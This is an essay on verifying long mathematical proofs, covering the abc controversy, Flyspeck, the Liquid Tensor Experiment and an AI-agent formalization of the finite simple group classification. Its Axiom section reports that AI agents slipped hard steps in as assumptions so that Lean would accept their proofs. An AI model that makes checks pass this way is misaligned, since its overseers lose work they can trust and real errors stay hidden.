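Mochizuki also objects that Scholze and Stix analysed a simplified theory without the algorithm. He says they neither proved nor precisely stated that their conclusion applies to the original theory, and wrote only that they were confident restoring the details would make no difference. This complaint is reasonable, because someone who refutes a simplified argument has to show that the simplification left out nothing essential.

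There are also settings where his strategy works. For example, keeping only the remainders on division by a prime p is a kind of blurring that makes the pth power map compatible with addition. With p = 3, (1 + 1)³ is 8, which leaves remainder 2, just like 1³ + 1³. Mochizuki also cites an argument by Gerd Faltings in which, under a special assumption, certain maps between elliptic curves leave the height unchanged.

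We can illustrate the disagreement with two thermometers, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. Both scales are copies of the real number line. If we identify them number for number, the freezing point of water gives 0 = 32, but this doesn't mean that either thermometer is faulty. Mochizuki accuses his critics of making a similar false identification. If we use the conversion formula instead, the readings agree, but we learn nothing new about the temperature by comparing them. Scholze and Stix think a correct comparison can do no more than this. For Mochizuki's proof to work, the algorithm has to provide something like an independent second reading.

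Kedlaya's judgement is useful because he is a mainstream number theorist from outside Kyoto. After occasional contact with experts and some further meetings, he concluded that the apparent inconsistency "had been caused by a miscommunication", and that the status of the theory was unresolved. If he is right, Scholze and Stix have not refuted the theory, but that does not prove the corollary. The conjecture remains unproved until somebody can justify the step.

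### Joshi's attempt

Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona thinks both sides are wrong. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) agrees with Mochizuki that the theory needs many distinct versions of arithmetic, called arithmetic holomorphic structures, and that they exist. The proof of Theorem 3.11 compares and averages quantities from many such structures. But in Joshi's view Mochizuki never proved that there is more than one, so the gap appears even before Corollary 3.12. Joshi says Scholze and Stix noticed this problem but wrongly inferred that distinct structures were impossible.

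Joshi constructs the structures with perfectoid fields, number systems that Scholze introduced for other purposes. Joshi concludes that his papers and Mochizuki's together prove the abc conjecture.

Woit reports that Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, and that all the experts he asked were pessimistic. Mochizuki compares what appear to be Joshi's preprints to the "hallucinations" of chatbots and says that their author lacks expertise in the relevant fields. Joshi's credentials have little bearing on whether his theorems are true. More usefully, Woit hopes that Joshi will submit the proof to a reputable journal. He sees little point in non-experts discussing it until another expert has worked through it, finds it convincing and can explain it.

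Joshi's work still matters for judging the original papers because he too says that the published argument is incomplete, even though he believes that the conjecture is proved and that Mochizuki was right about the main idea.

### Attempts to write the step in Lean

In a comment on Woit's post, Timothy Chow wrote that nobody on Mochizuki's side had shown any sign of thinking that formalizing the proof was feasible and worthwhile. But soon afterward, Mochizuki devoted part of his October 2025 report to the importance of Lean for his theory, and in April 2026 he announced that he and several colleagues had started to write code.

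He values Lean mainly as a means of communication. He thinks the logic of the disputed step is simple, and that people who won't believe this also won't study the papers closely enough to see it. A formal version would give them a precise record that they couldn't misread.

Mochizuki's plan has five stages. The first is the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, and the group was early in this stage in April 2026. Mochizuki had split the step in two by adding a "Theorem 3.11.5" that is not in the published papers. The code covers the second part, from Theorem 3.11.5 to Corollary 3.12. He describes the code as skeletal and did not release it because it needed more detail before the public could use it.

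Skeletal code can be perfectly correct and leave the hard part undone. The simplified version of the argument, with N = 10, looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem height_bound (h E : Nat) (fits : 10 * h ≤ h + E) :
    9 * h ≤ E := by omega
```

The tactic `omega` does whole-number arithmetic, and the kernel accepts the result. But all the disputed mathematics is in the theorem's assumption `fits`, which somebody would still have to prove from the definitions. Until Mochizuki releases his code, outsiders can't tell which of the contested claims it proves and which it assumes.

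#### Project LANA

A separate group, Project LANA (Lean for ANAbelian geometry), has been trying to understand the same step well enough to formalize it. ZEN University, an online university in Japan, runs the project. Preparations began in the autumn of 2023 and full-scale work a year later, but the group kept its existence secret until March 2026.

The project's five core members, led by Fumiharu Kato, are well chosen. Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz had led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a successful Lean formalization that Scholze had asked for and helped with. Kedlaya had followed Mochizuki's theory since 2015. Hoshi, who works with Mochizuki, joined to explain the theory to the others. The core team and about seven younger members held intensive meetings in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States.

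They kept getting stuck at the same place. At the project's announcement, Topaz said they had approached it from several directions and could now describe it precisely enough to formalize, but could not get past it. Hoshi, who had spent more than a year explaining how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, admitted that many members still felt "some insurmountable wall there".

The group published an interim report on July 17, 2026. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many members find two things unclear in the original papers. One is why two calculations of the q-pilot's volume, a measure of size related to its height, must agree "tautologically". The other is how to identify one of the algorithm's several possible outputs with the data that the input determines. In the simplified version, this is roughly like asking why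 the q-pilot has to be in the range.

LANA's members suspend judgement on whether Mochizuki has proved the conjecture. They say the proof may have a gap, but they may also not yet understand the theory deeply enough. Their uncertainty still counts against the published proof, because readers with this much expertise, time and help from a close colleague of Mochizuki should be able to follow a step whose logic he describes as "very simple and elementary".

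#### What Lean could settle

A complete formal proof of the abc conjecture would end the main controversy at once, as Chow points out. Any remaining quarrels about labels would be a side issue. But failure to produce one proves very little, because a rejection by the proof assistant's kernel shows only that the particular attempt was wrong, and Mochizuki can always say that the formalizers misunderstood him.

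Lean also cannot check the opposing claim, that Mochizuki's papers contain no proof. That claim is about what a text means to a sufficiently capable reader, and nobody knows how to turn it into a theorem. Someone could refute a particular formal version of Corollary 3.12, but Mochizuki could reply that he intended a different statement. As Topaz says, only people can judge whether the formal definitions and statements are the right ones. A disproof of the abc conjecture would settle the matter, but Chow doubts that anybody believes one exists.

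The kernel can check a proof only after someone has written out every step, and nobody has managed to write the disputed step in a form that the others accept. Trying has still been worthwhile, because LANA can now say much more exactly what it doesn't understand, and Mochizuki can answer a more definite question.

### Disagreement is not exhaustion

The referees of the Kepler conjecture proof ran out of energy, although they agreed that it was almost certainly right. More referees or more time might have got them further. With Mochizuki's proof, people who put in more effort have mostly come back to the same passage. The earlier calculation of how many errors several referees would miss does not apply here, because it assumes that once a referee finds an error, everyone agrees that it is one.

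Mathematicians usually reach agreement quickly. An anonymous commenter on Woit's post reports pointing out eight to ten serious errors in papers over ten years. Typically, the author spent a couple of days thinking the commenter had misunderstood, then agreed there was a gap, tried for a couple of months to fix it, and withdrew the claim. Wiles did the same, except that he fixed the gap. Scholze and Stix raised their objection in 2018, and Mochizuki still denies that there is anything to fix.

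Counting supporters won't settle whether the proof is correct. Mochizuki says that quite a number of professional mathematicians understand the theory well. But people who get stuck tend to give up and work on something else, so those who remain are mostly the ones who accept it. Many sceptics rely on Scholze and Stix and have not read Mochizuki's papers. Mochizuki describes a vicious circle in which nobody wants to study the theory without some confidence that it is correct, which they can gain only by studying it. Kedlaya agrees that the belief in a fatal inconsistency helped to stall the community's efforts.

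LANA's verdict is more informative because its members had broken this circle. They put in the time, and Kedlaya had promised to spend "social capital" persuading other number theorists if the project reached a positive conclusion.

Length is not the main obstacle. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

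No AI system seems to have proved the abc conjecture by early December 2026, and it remains open. *Eine neue Geometrie*, in the German magazine Spektrum, describes a field still divided over Mochizuki's claim, in which some mathematicians are trying to free anabelian geometry from its association with the dispute. If an AI system proved the conjecture by a different method, number theorists could use the result straight away, but they would still not know whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

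## Formal verification: the Flyspeck project, 2003–2014

In January 2003, before the *Annals* had published his proof of the Kepler conjecture, Thomas Hales announced that he would have proof assistants check all of it. He was frustrated by the delay and hoped to bypass the referees. He and a large international team completed the formal proof, in a project called Flyspeck, on August 10, 2014. By then they were checking a different proof from the one the referees had read.

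### The formal statement

The team kept the statement as short as they could, because people have to read it to know what the computer has proved. Every ball has radius 1, and a set V of points, the centres of the balls, stands for the packing. V counts as a packing if no two different points in it are less than 2 apart, since the balls then don't overlap. In ordinary notation, the theorem is:

> For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² points of V.

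Dividing by r³ converts this bound to a density, because a container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one packed ball. The balls therefore fill at most a fraction π/√18 + c/r of the container. As the container grows, c/r approaches zero, leaving Kepler's figure of about 0.74.

The error term is needed because a ball whose centre is just inside the container sticks out of it. A container of radius 1 can hold one centre, which gives a "density" of 1, so for such a packing c has to be at least 0.26. The theorem gives no value for c, but Hales cites an informal calculation that c = 24,373 works for every packing. With that value, the container would need a radius of more than two million before the error fell below 0.01, but for any fixed c the error tends to zero as the radius grows.

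The team avoided defining volume in the statement by counting centres. With a cubical container, the statement would not have needed π either. The theorem also does not include uniqueness. The grocer's pyramid is not the only densest packing, because shifting its layers gives infinitely many others that are equally dense.

The short statement still depends on definitions of π, distance, square roots and other terms. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017), the official account of the project, therefore lists familiar, formally proved facts about these definitions. One is that the square root of a non-negative number x is non-negative and its square is x.

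### The blueprint

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the original faithfully, and revisionists, who rebuild it. He calls himself a revisionist. Each week he asked whether it would help more to improve the mathematics or to formalize what he had, and until shortly before the end he chose to improve the mathematics.

In 2012 Hales published the blueprint, the detailed text on which the formal proof is based, as a book, *Dense Sphere Packings*. It uses Marchal's way of dividing up space, which makes the text simpler but requires more cases and longer calculations. This trade-off suited a proof assistant, but it would not have suited the *Annals* referees, who could check the text but not the code.

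Because the blueprint fixed the statement of each lemma, people could work on one without knowing the rest of the proof. Mark Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), counts about 700 lemmas in the main text, each with a cash bounty. Contributors sent in proof scripts (files of proof commands), which Hales reran before adding them to the project. Around ten people earned bounties, and a group in Hanoi did much of the work.

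Flyspeck divided the checking, as in the classification of finite simple groups, but avoided the main weakness of that approach. The proof assistant HOL Light checked both the lemmas and the argument that together they imply the theorem. That argument would have failed if the lemmas had left out a case.

Two parts of the project defined planar graphs differently. One used a procedure for drawing them loop by loop, and the other used Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of points, lines and regions. The team had to prove how the two definitions were related before they could get a clean final theorem.

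### Checking the text and the three calculations

The proof has four parts: the mathematical text, the list of tame graphs (the patterns that a counterexample could have), the linear programs that rule out each graph, and about a thousand nonlinear inequalities.

HOL Light verified the text. Its kernel has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. According to Adams, the scripts for the text expand into about 1.3 billion basic steps. The computer takes about five hours to check them, while a person checking one step every second without sleeping would need 41 years.

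Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow verified the list of graphs in Isabelle. They rewrote Hales's Java program as functions inside Isabelle's logic so they could prove theorems about it. They then proved that the new program can't miss a tame graph, ran it, and had Isabelle compare the output with the list. To save time, the program discards unsuitable graphs as it goes, but its test is deliberately lenient. Keeping a graph that isn't tame only adds a case for the linear programs to rule out, whereas discarding a tame one could hide a counterexample.

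Marchal's partition changed the definition of "tame", so the team had to produce a new list. It had 18,762 graphs instead of 2,771, and the program went through about two billion graphs to find them.

For each graph, the task was to show that certain linear conditions contradict each other. Here is a small case, adapted from the official account:

> x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15,  x + y ≤ 6,  x ≥ 5

Multiplying the second condition by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts the third condition. With many variables, the hard part is finding suitable multipliers, which the team did with ordinary, unverified software. HOL Light only had to multiply and add, so a bug in the unverified software couldn't lead to a false theorem. HOL Light could verify all 43,078 linear programs in about 15 hours.

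The inequalities took much more computing time. Flyspeck proved them with interval arithmetic, as the original proof had. Suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. In this range x is at least 1 and arctan x is at most 1.11, so the difference is at least −0.11, which doesn't prove that it is positive. Cutting the range in half would be enough here, but not for the harder inequalities with six edge lengths.

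A better method uses the slope of the function. At the midpoint, x = 1.5, the function is at least 0.517 and its slope is at most 0.693. The slope changes at a rate of at most 0.5 in this range, and no x in the range is more than 0.5 from the midpoint. So the function differs from its midpoint value by at most

> 0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.409

It is therefore at least 0.517 − 0.409 = 0.108, which is positive, and we didn't have to cut the range at all. (The official account gives the formula for the slope's rate of change with the wrong sign. This is harmless, because only the size matters, but it got through refereeing.)

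HOL Light can't use the processor's fast built-in arithmetic to verify the inequalities, because every sum and product has to be a theorem. This makes the calculation slower by orders of magnitude. Alexey Solovyev made the calculation feasible with many optimizations, such as building large addition and multiplication tables inside HOL Light and looking up results in them. The team split the inequalities into more than 23,000 smaller ones and checked them on Microsoft's cloud. This took about 5,000 processor hours, but less than a week of real time because 32 cores shared the work.

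The team split these calculations across roughly 600 sessions of HOL Light, which normally can't pass theorems between sessions. They built a modified version that accepts a theorem from another session without its proof if a digital fingerprint of the theorem, including all the definitions and axioms behind it, matches exactly.

### Twenty work-years

Flyspeck produced about half a million lines of proof scripts and took about 20 work-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 40,000 hours for a text of about 300 pages, or more than 130 hours a page. The journal editors surveyed by Geist and colleagues allowed at most four hours a page for checking an ordinary paper.

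The comparison exaggerates the work needed to formalize a page of text, because the 20 years also cover the three calculations and much of the background. John Harrison built large libraries of theorems on geometry, calculus and volume that other HOL Light users could reuse. The team also did some of the work twice, writing early versions of the linear programs in Isabelle and of the inequalities in Coq, then reworking both in HOL Light.

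Hales predicted the total work well. According to Adams, he forecast in 2003 that the project would take 20 work-years. In 2009, Hales and colleagues repeated this estimate and thought the project was about halfway through, which was also roughly right.

### What Flyspeck found and what it left uncertified

The team corrected hundreds of small errors, the most significant of which was the gap in the main estimate. The official account does not separate errors in the published proof from those in drafts of the blueprint, so "hundreds" is a poor measure of what the *Annals* referees missed.

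Bauer and Nipkow's work also uncovered a bug in the Java program, in a shortcut that exploits symmetry. The original list of graphs was complete only because the 1998 calculation never reached the faulty code. When Hales used the program for an early draft of the blueprint, it missed two graphs. A referee who checked only the program's 1998 output would not have found the bug.

None of these errors affected the truth of the theorem. But Flyspeck certified a different proof from the one Hales submitted in 1998 and the version published in 2006. The formal proof divides space differently, uses a completely different collection of inequalities and has a different list of graphs. Hales and colleagues write that they cannot assert that the original text is free of errors or the original code free of bugs. The main part of the original proof that has been formally checked is its list of graphs,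 which Bauer and Nipkow checked before the definition of "tame" changed.

So the panel's 99% certainty was never tested directly. The referees were right that the conjecture was true. They were also right that the general approach worked, since the new proof follows the same outline. It is still unknown whether every step of the 2006 proof is correct, and few people now have a reason to check.

### The hand translation

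In a single HOL Light session, the team proved that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. They proved the inequalities in other HOL Light sessions and the completeness of the list in Isabelle. Nobody could move the Isabelle proof into HOL Light automatically, because part of it consists of running a compiled program and accepting the result, which the HOL Light kernel does not allow.

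People translated the statement by hand, including the definitions of "plane graph" and "tame", and HOL Light accepts the translated statement without proof. Hales calls this "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project."

An error in the translation would matter only if it made the HOL Light definition of a tame graph include graphs that the Isabelle definition excluded. Isabelle's tame graphs have no regions with more than six sides. If the HOL Light version had accidentally allowed seven, the proof would have rested on the assumption that the list included every suitable graph with a seven-sided region, although the Isabelle search had not covered such graphs. That assumption might be false, and the proof would then be invalid. If the HOL Light version had accidentally allowed only five sides, the error would have been discovered, because the proof in HOL Light has to show that every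 counterexample gives a tame graph, and this step would have failed for those with six-sided regions.

There are good reasons to think the translation is right. It required no new mathematics, only copying definitions between two similar languages, and both systems got their list of graphs from the same file. According to the official account, the statement also concerns finitely many graphs with at most fifteen points each. In principle, one could write it as a huge but finite logic problem whose answer doesn't depend on the proof assistant.

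The gap between Isabelle and HOL Light still remained in 2022, when Hales described some later attempts to close it. In 2018, Freek Wiedijk and Harrison produced another translation, partly by machine, but someone still had to compare it with the first. Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could itself verify the whole list in about 3,000 hours. Automatic translation between proof assistants has improved since then. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) presents a way to turn HOL Light theorems about real numbers and several other kinds of data into Rocq theorems, but Flyspeck would need a translation from Isabelle into HOL Light.

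### Rechecks and a partial audit

Computers at Radboud University in the Netherlands reran all the inequalities in October 2014, taking about 9,370 processor hours and getting identical results. Hales reports that at least three groups have checked every part of the proof: the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Urban is also an author of the official account, so the referee is the only clear outsider.

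Rerunning a formal proof is more useful than rerunning the original programs would have been, because the kernel checks each step again. But Adams, who helped manage the project, thinks rerunning the proof is not enough. To show why, his paper reproduces part of a Flyspeck script that he secretly altered so that HOL Light accepts a false theorem, and he challenges readers to work out how.

The trick relies on a known weakness of HOL Light. Its users write proof scripts in OCaml, a general programming language powerful enough to interfere with the proof assistant. For instance, a script can change the name of the constant "true" to "false" after HOL Light has proved something about it. A contributor is very unlikely to do this by accident, but Flyspeck paid outsiders for each lemma, and Adams argues that an auditor should assume bad intent.

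To guard against such tricks, Adams recorded the basic steps of the main text's proof and replayed them in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant built for checking other systems' proofs. The replay doesn't use the scripts, so any tricks in them don't carry over. It took about six hours, added no axioms and ended with the same theorem. However, this audit covered only the main text, with all three calculations as assumptions. Adams says it wasn't a proper audit, because he had worked on Flyspeck himself.

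### The panel and Flyspeck compared

| | *Annals* panel | Flyspeck |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 referees | 22 authors of the official account, and other contributors |
| Time | About 4 years | 11½ years |
| Proof checked | The original | A rebuilt version |
| Coverage | Text, and parts of the code | Every step, apart from the hand translation |
| Result | "99% certain" | A formal theorem, with one statement carried over by hand |

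Flyspeck took a great deal of work to increase confidence in a theorem that most mathematicians already believed, but it gave a better kind of assurance because the remaining doubt is easier to investigate. The panel's remaining doubt could have been about any of thousands of passages and calculations. Most of the doubt about Flyspeck is about a few identifiable things, such as the formal statement, the translated definitions and the software that joined the sessions, and an auditor can examine each of them separately.

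Anyone can also download Flyspeck and check the main part on a laptop in an afternoon. Before that, a mathematician who wasn't satisfied with the panel's 99% certainty had to take the referees' word or repeat years of their work.

The official account of the formal proof still went through refereeing at *Forum of Mathematics, Pi*, which received it in November 2014 and accepted it in December 2016. The referees reran the proof scripts and suggested improvements, but they did not have to follow 300 pages of geometry to judge whether the proof was correct. Hales and colleagues point out that only a small part of auditing a formal proof requires a specialist in the mathematics, and that any trained user of HOL Light and Isabelle can do the rest.

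## Speed: the Liquid Tensor Experiment

In December 2020, Peter Scholze, who had disputed Mochizuki's proof in 2018, asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized the part that worried him in less than six months and the whole theorem in 19 months. Flyspeck had taken eleven years. Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, write that refereeing a complex result "regularly takes multiple years". The project looks like good evidence that formalization can be faster than refereeing, although the two are harder to compare than these times suggest.

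### The theorem

Scholze and Dustin Clausen want to replace the topological space, one of the foundations of modern mathematics. A topology specifies which points of an object are close together, and it doesn't combine well with algebra. For example, the real numbers can have their usual topology or one where no point is close to any other. Sending each number to itself matches these two versions perfectly as groups, but they are not isomorphic as topological groups because their topologies differ. In ordinary algebra a perfect match is always an isomorphism, and many algebraic tools rely on this.

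Their replacement, the condensed set, describes a space by how "profinite" sets map into it. Scholze compares profinite sets to clouds of dust. In *Liquid tensor experiment* (Scholze 2020), the post in which he set the challenge, he explains them with decimals. All the infinite strings of digits after a decimal point form a profinite set. This set becomes the unbroken interval from 0 to 1 only when we glue together strings that represent the same number, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000….

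The new foundations also have to work for functional analysis, which studies spaces that are often infinite-dimensional. For this, Clausen and Scholze needed a notion of completeness, which roughly means that sequences that ought to have a limit do have one. Their first version worked well for other number systems but failed for the real numbers. For those they introduced liquid vector spaces, and the theorem is what makes these behave well algebraically. It says that, whenever 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1,

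> Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

Here V is a p-Banach space, a complete space in which multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its size by |a|^p. M is a space of measures, which are ways of distributing weight over a profinite set, and its definition depends on p′.

Ext¹ records the ways to build a larger group out of two given ones. For example, two copies of the group with two elements can simply sit side by side as pairs, or they can form the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 with addition modulo 4. When Ext¹ is zero, the side-by-side construction is the only one. (The higher Ext groups record more complicated constructions of a similar kind.)

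### Why Scholze wanted a check

According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Scholze worked out the proof during one week in July 2019, almost entirely in his head. He finished it that Friday despite a hangover, because he doubted he could rebuild the argument after a weekend away. He wrote it down in November.

A year later Scholze still had "some small lingering doubts". He thought that nobody else had dared to look at the details, and as far as he knew, every study group on condensed mathematics had stopped before reaching this proof. Other mathematicians would use the theorem without checking its proof, so a mistake might never be found. He wrote that "being 99.9% sure is not enough" for a result this fundamental.

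He also distrusted his own persuasiveness. He had twice received full marks for a wrong solution in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Later, some top mathematicians accepted his proof of a well-known conjecture, but the proof turned out to contain a fatal mistake.

The core of the argument in Scholze (2026), *Lectures on Analytic Geometry*, takes only about nine pages, but its main statement alternates "for every" and "there exists" three times. Their order matters because, for example, for every number there exists a larger one, but there does not exist a number larger than every number. In Scholze's proof, one constant has to work for all the lattices under consideration, while another may depend on the lattice. A referee could follow every line and still not notice if the first constant also depended on the lattice.

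### Timeline and method

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 5, 2020 | Scholze posts the challenge on Xena, Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean |
| May 29, 2021 | Lean accepts Theorem 9.4, the core of the proof |
| June 5, 2021 | Scholze announces this on the same blog |
| July 14, 2022 | Lean accepts the whole theorem |

Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, had asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the project. He was afraid of spending two years on it only to hear "we already knew this, Peter proved it". Commelin (2023), in *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, says that he started with Theorem 9.4 because it was the main technical ingredient Scholze was unsure about. He spent a month writing just the statement in Lean, then opened the project to others.

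Commelin and Patrick Massot expanded Scholze's lecture notes into a blueprint. Massot's software linked the blueprint to the Lean code and graphed the dependencies between lemmas. Commelin posted pieces of the proof on Zulip, the Lean community's discussion board, and people chose those that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student at Cambridge, spent a week on Gordan's lemma because it was close to his field.

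Contributors could also use results that nobody had formalized yet. This line, from Commelin and Topaz, is an example:

```
instance : abelian (Condensed Ab) := sorry
```

The Lean statement is that condensed abelian groups have the good algebraic properties that topological groups lack, and `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. Other people could rely on the statement while somebody worked on the proof. As in Flyspeck, contributors didn't need to understand the whole argument.

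Scholze answered questions on Zulip throughout. "He was always within reach," Commelin told Quanta Magazine.

The second half was to deduce the theorem from Theorem 9.4. Scholze wasn't worried about this part, but it took more than 13 months because Lean's library lacked much of the standard algebra. The Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a progress report, lists some of the additions, including a general definition of Ext and the snake lemma, a textbook result. A referee would have taken nearly all of this for granted.

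The finished code had 90,967 lines and contained 3,400 lemmas and 2,360 definitions, according to the discussion thread *blogpost* (Commelin 2022). Commelin drafted the completion announcement there, crediting 18 people with the formalization and six more with technical help.

### What Scholze learned

Scholze wrote in June 2021 that the written proof was correct "up to some usual slight imprecisions". But one problem with quotient norms had him "sweating a little bit". A quotient combines many elements into one, whose size is the infimum of their sizes, the largest number that none of them falls below. If the sizes are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the infimum is 0, although no element has size 0. An argument that relies on choosing an element at most 1% larger than the infimum works when the infimum is positive but can fail when it is 0. The 2026 edition of the notes deals with this case explicitly.

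The team fixed the problem with very minor changes. Scholze said it was still exactly the kind of oversight he had worried about, because the proof might have failed if some of its constants had been very different from what he had claimed.

He also learned why his proof works, which he says he had not understood when he set the challenge. The proof has to split an element into N pieces, each about 1/N of its size. In a p-Banach space with p = 1/2, halving a vector leaves it with about 71% of its size, so equal pieces are too big. The proof therefore replaces real numbers with series that have whole-number coefficients, such as 3 + T + 4T², which becomes 3.14 when T is 1/10. The sizes of these series add in the ordinary way. A whole number can be split into equal or nearly equal whole numbers, as in 7 = 3 + 2 + 2. The key lemma is that an element of size c splits into N pieces of size at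 most c/N + d, where d doesn't depend on c.

Proving this lemma requires convex geometry, including Gordan's lemma. When Scholze saw how much convex geometry the team had to formalize, he realized that the proof turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers.

The formalization also simplified part of the proof. Scholze had used Breen–Deligne resolutions, whose existence depends on technical results in homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The team found that an easier construction, due to Mac Lane, could replace them. The replacement required a lemma that, to the team's knowledge, was not in the literature.

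After the project ended, Scholze said that the first half had "radically changed" his confidence, because he could watch the team follow his manuscript line by line and catch small slips. The second half did not add to his confidence, which he joked was already at 100%. He thought it was not feasible to check all of the more than 1,000 definitions behind the final statement.

### Was it faster than refereeing?

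No referee seems to have been working on the proof during the formalization. The proof was in lecture notes, and Scholze released what he calls a "stable citable version" only in May 2026. The journal *Experimental Mathematics* published his challenge but not the proof. Since then, some readers have relied on Lean instead of checking the argument themselves. *Aspects of Condensed Mathematics* (2025) states the theorem and, "instead of a proof", tells the story of the formalization.

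We can only estimate how long refereeing would have taken. In the 2026 edition, the statement of the main result, its proof and the appendices fill 36 pages. At the rates journal editors gave for ordinary papers, refereeing those pages would take 9 to 144 hours of work. Editors allow about 14 weeks for a 20-page paper, or about 25 weeks for 36 pages at the same rate. The Lean team happened to take exactly 25 weeks to formalize the core.

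Formalization therefore wasn't clearly faster than an ordinary referee's report, and it took far more work. Nobody seems to have published the total hours, but Commelin had a funded position to work on the project. If he worked on it full-time, he alone spent about 3,200 hours.

However, Scholze wanted more certainty than an ordinary report gives, and this proof was unusually hard to read. Commelin already knew condensed mathematics, but in *Breaking the one-mind-barrier* (Commelin 2022) he says his attempts to understand the written version "all failed dramatically".

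It is fairer to compare the project with attempts to check every step of a difficult proof. Several teams took about three years to work through Perelman's 70 pages, and the *Annals* panel on the Kepler conjecture gave up after four years. The project took only 19 months, so formalization was probably faster than the kind of refereeing that could have settled Scholze's doubts.

#### How much the author's help counted

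Scholze's help must have saved the team a great deal of time. Few referees have such easy access to an author, but Wiles's referees did, and they found the serious gap in his proof within a summer. Some of the speed of the Liquid Tensor Experiment may therefore have come from access to Scholze, and journals could give referees similar access to authors without any software.

But an author's help is safer in a formalization than in refereeing. A persuasive author can lead a referee to overlook a gap, as Scholze knew from experience. In Lean, his explanations helped only if somebody could turn them into code that the kernel accepted.

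In Project LANA, by comparison, Commelin and Topaz had help from a close colleague of Mochizuki, but the group still could not get past the disputed step after nearly two years of full-scale work. Skilled formalizers can work quickly when the author can supply the missing details, but they make little progress when nobody can.

#### Whether one project supports a general claim

The project had other advantages that most papers lack. Scholze was famous enough to attract contributors, and Commelin expected his name to be "an enormous boost for Lean". Scholze thought the argument used mostly undergraduate mathematics. *Why formalize mathematics?* describes the target as a small, very technical part of a much larger theory, and says that formalization still took too much time for journals to ask for it with every paper.

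The 19 months also don't include the years other people spent building Lean's library, mathlib. According to *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, mathlib had only 25 maintainers in 2022, and they worried about keeping up as it grew.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment team wrote about 57,000 lines a year, somewhat more than Flyspeck's roughly 43,000. Lines in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but Flyspeck seems to have taken longer mostly because it was a much bigger job.

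In 2022, the evidence supported only the claim that formalization could be faster than a complete human check for a short, difficult proof with a cooperative author and a strong team. AI has since made a much broader claim plausible. The swarm of agents that formalized a graduate textbook in 2026 wrote about 130,000 lines in a week, more than the Liquid Tensor Experiment contains in total.

Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own results. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, November 2026) gives basic prompts for any paper under 150 pages that relies only on results already in mathlib. An author who uses them doesn't need a famous name or a team of volunteers, and can finish the check before a journal has found a referee.

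## How many errors refereeing leaves in long proofs

Measuring how many errors referees miss requires rechecking published mathematics. This used to take so long that people did it only for a few famous theorems, but AI agents can now do it on a large scale. In the biggest recheck so far, Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups and found 34 noteworthy problems, all repairable, in a proof of about 15,000 pages, or roughly one for every 440 pages.

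### Axiom's recheck of the classification

Axiom's engineers and mathematicians began on October 1, 2026, with a plan of 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Dozens of AI agents started work the next day and within 24 days produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Each agent took a task, searched for existing results, and wrote a formal proof or passed missing prerequisites on to other agents.

Early on, agents often got past a hard step by adding it as an assumption. Lean accepts such a proof because a theorem with an extra assumption can be valid. According to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a report in a Chinese technology publication, Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on these assumptions. An agent that assumes a flawed step will never find the flaw, so the error count would mean little if the assumptions had remained. The finished proof relies only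 on Lean's standard axioms.

Huxiu reports that the agents logged hundreds of anomalies. Axiom describes most of the problems as minor: typos, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. Huxiu calls all 34 of the noteworthy ones major logical deviations, but 机器之心 says they include misprints and missing conditions as well as arguments that the team had to redo. So the agents probably found fewer than 34 serious logical errors.

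### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definitions. An involution is an element, other than the identity, that undoes itself when repeated. The centralizer of an involution t, written C(t), consists of all the elements of the group G that commute with t. O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is one along which a group can split into smaller groups.) G is unbalanced if, for some involution t,

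> O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G).

For example, let G be the group of rearrangements of seven objects that need an even number of swaps, and let t swap 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The three rotations of objects 5, 6 and 7, including the identity, commute with t. They form a normal subgroup of the centralizer of t, because everything that commutes with t rearranges those three objects only among themselves. But G is simple, so O(G) contains only the identity, and G is unbalanced. With five objects, only four elements commute with t, so the centralizer has no nontrivial subgroup of odd order and the group is balanced.

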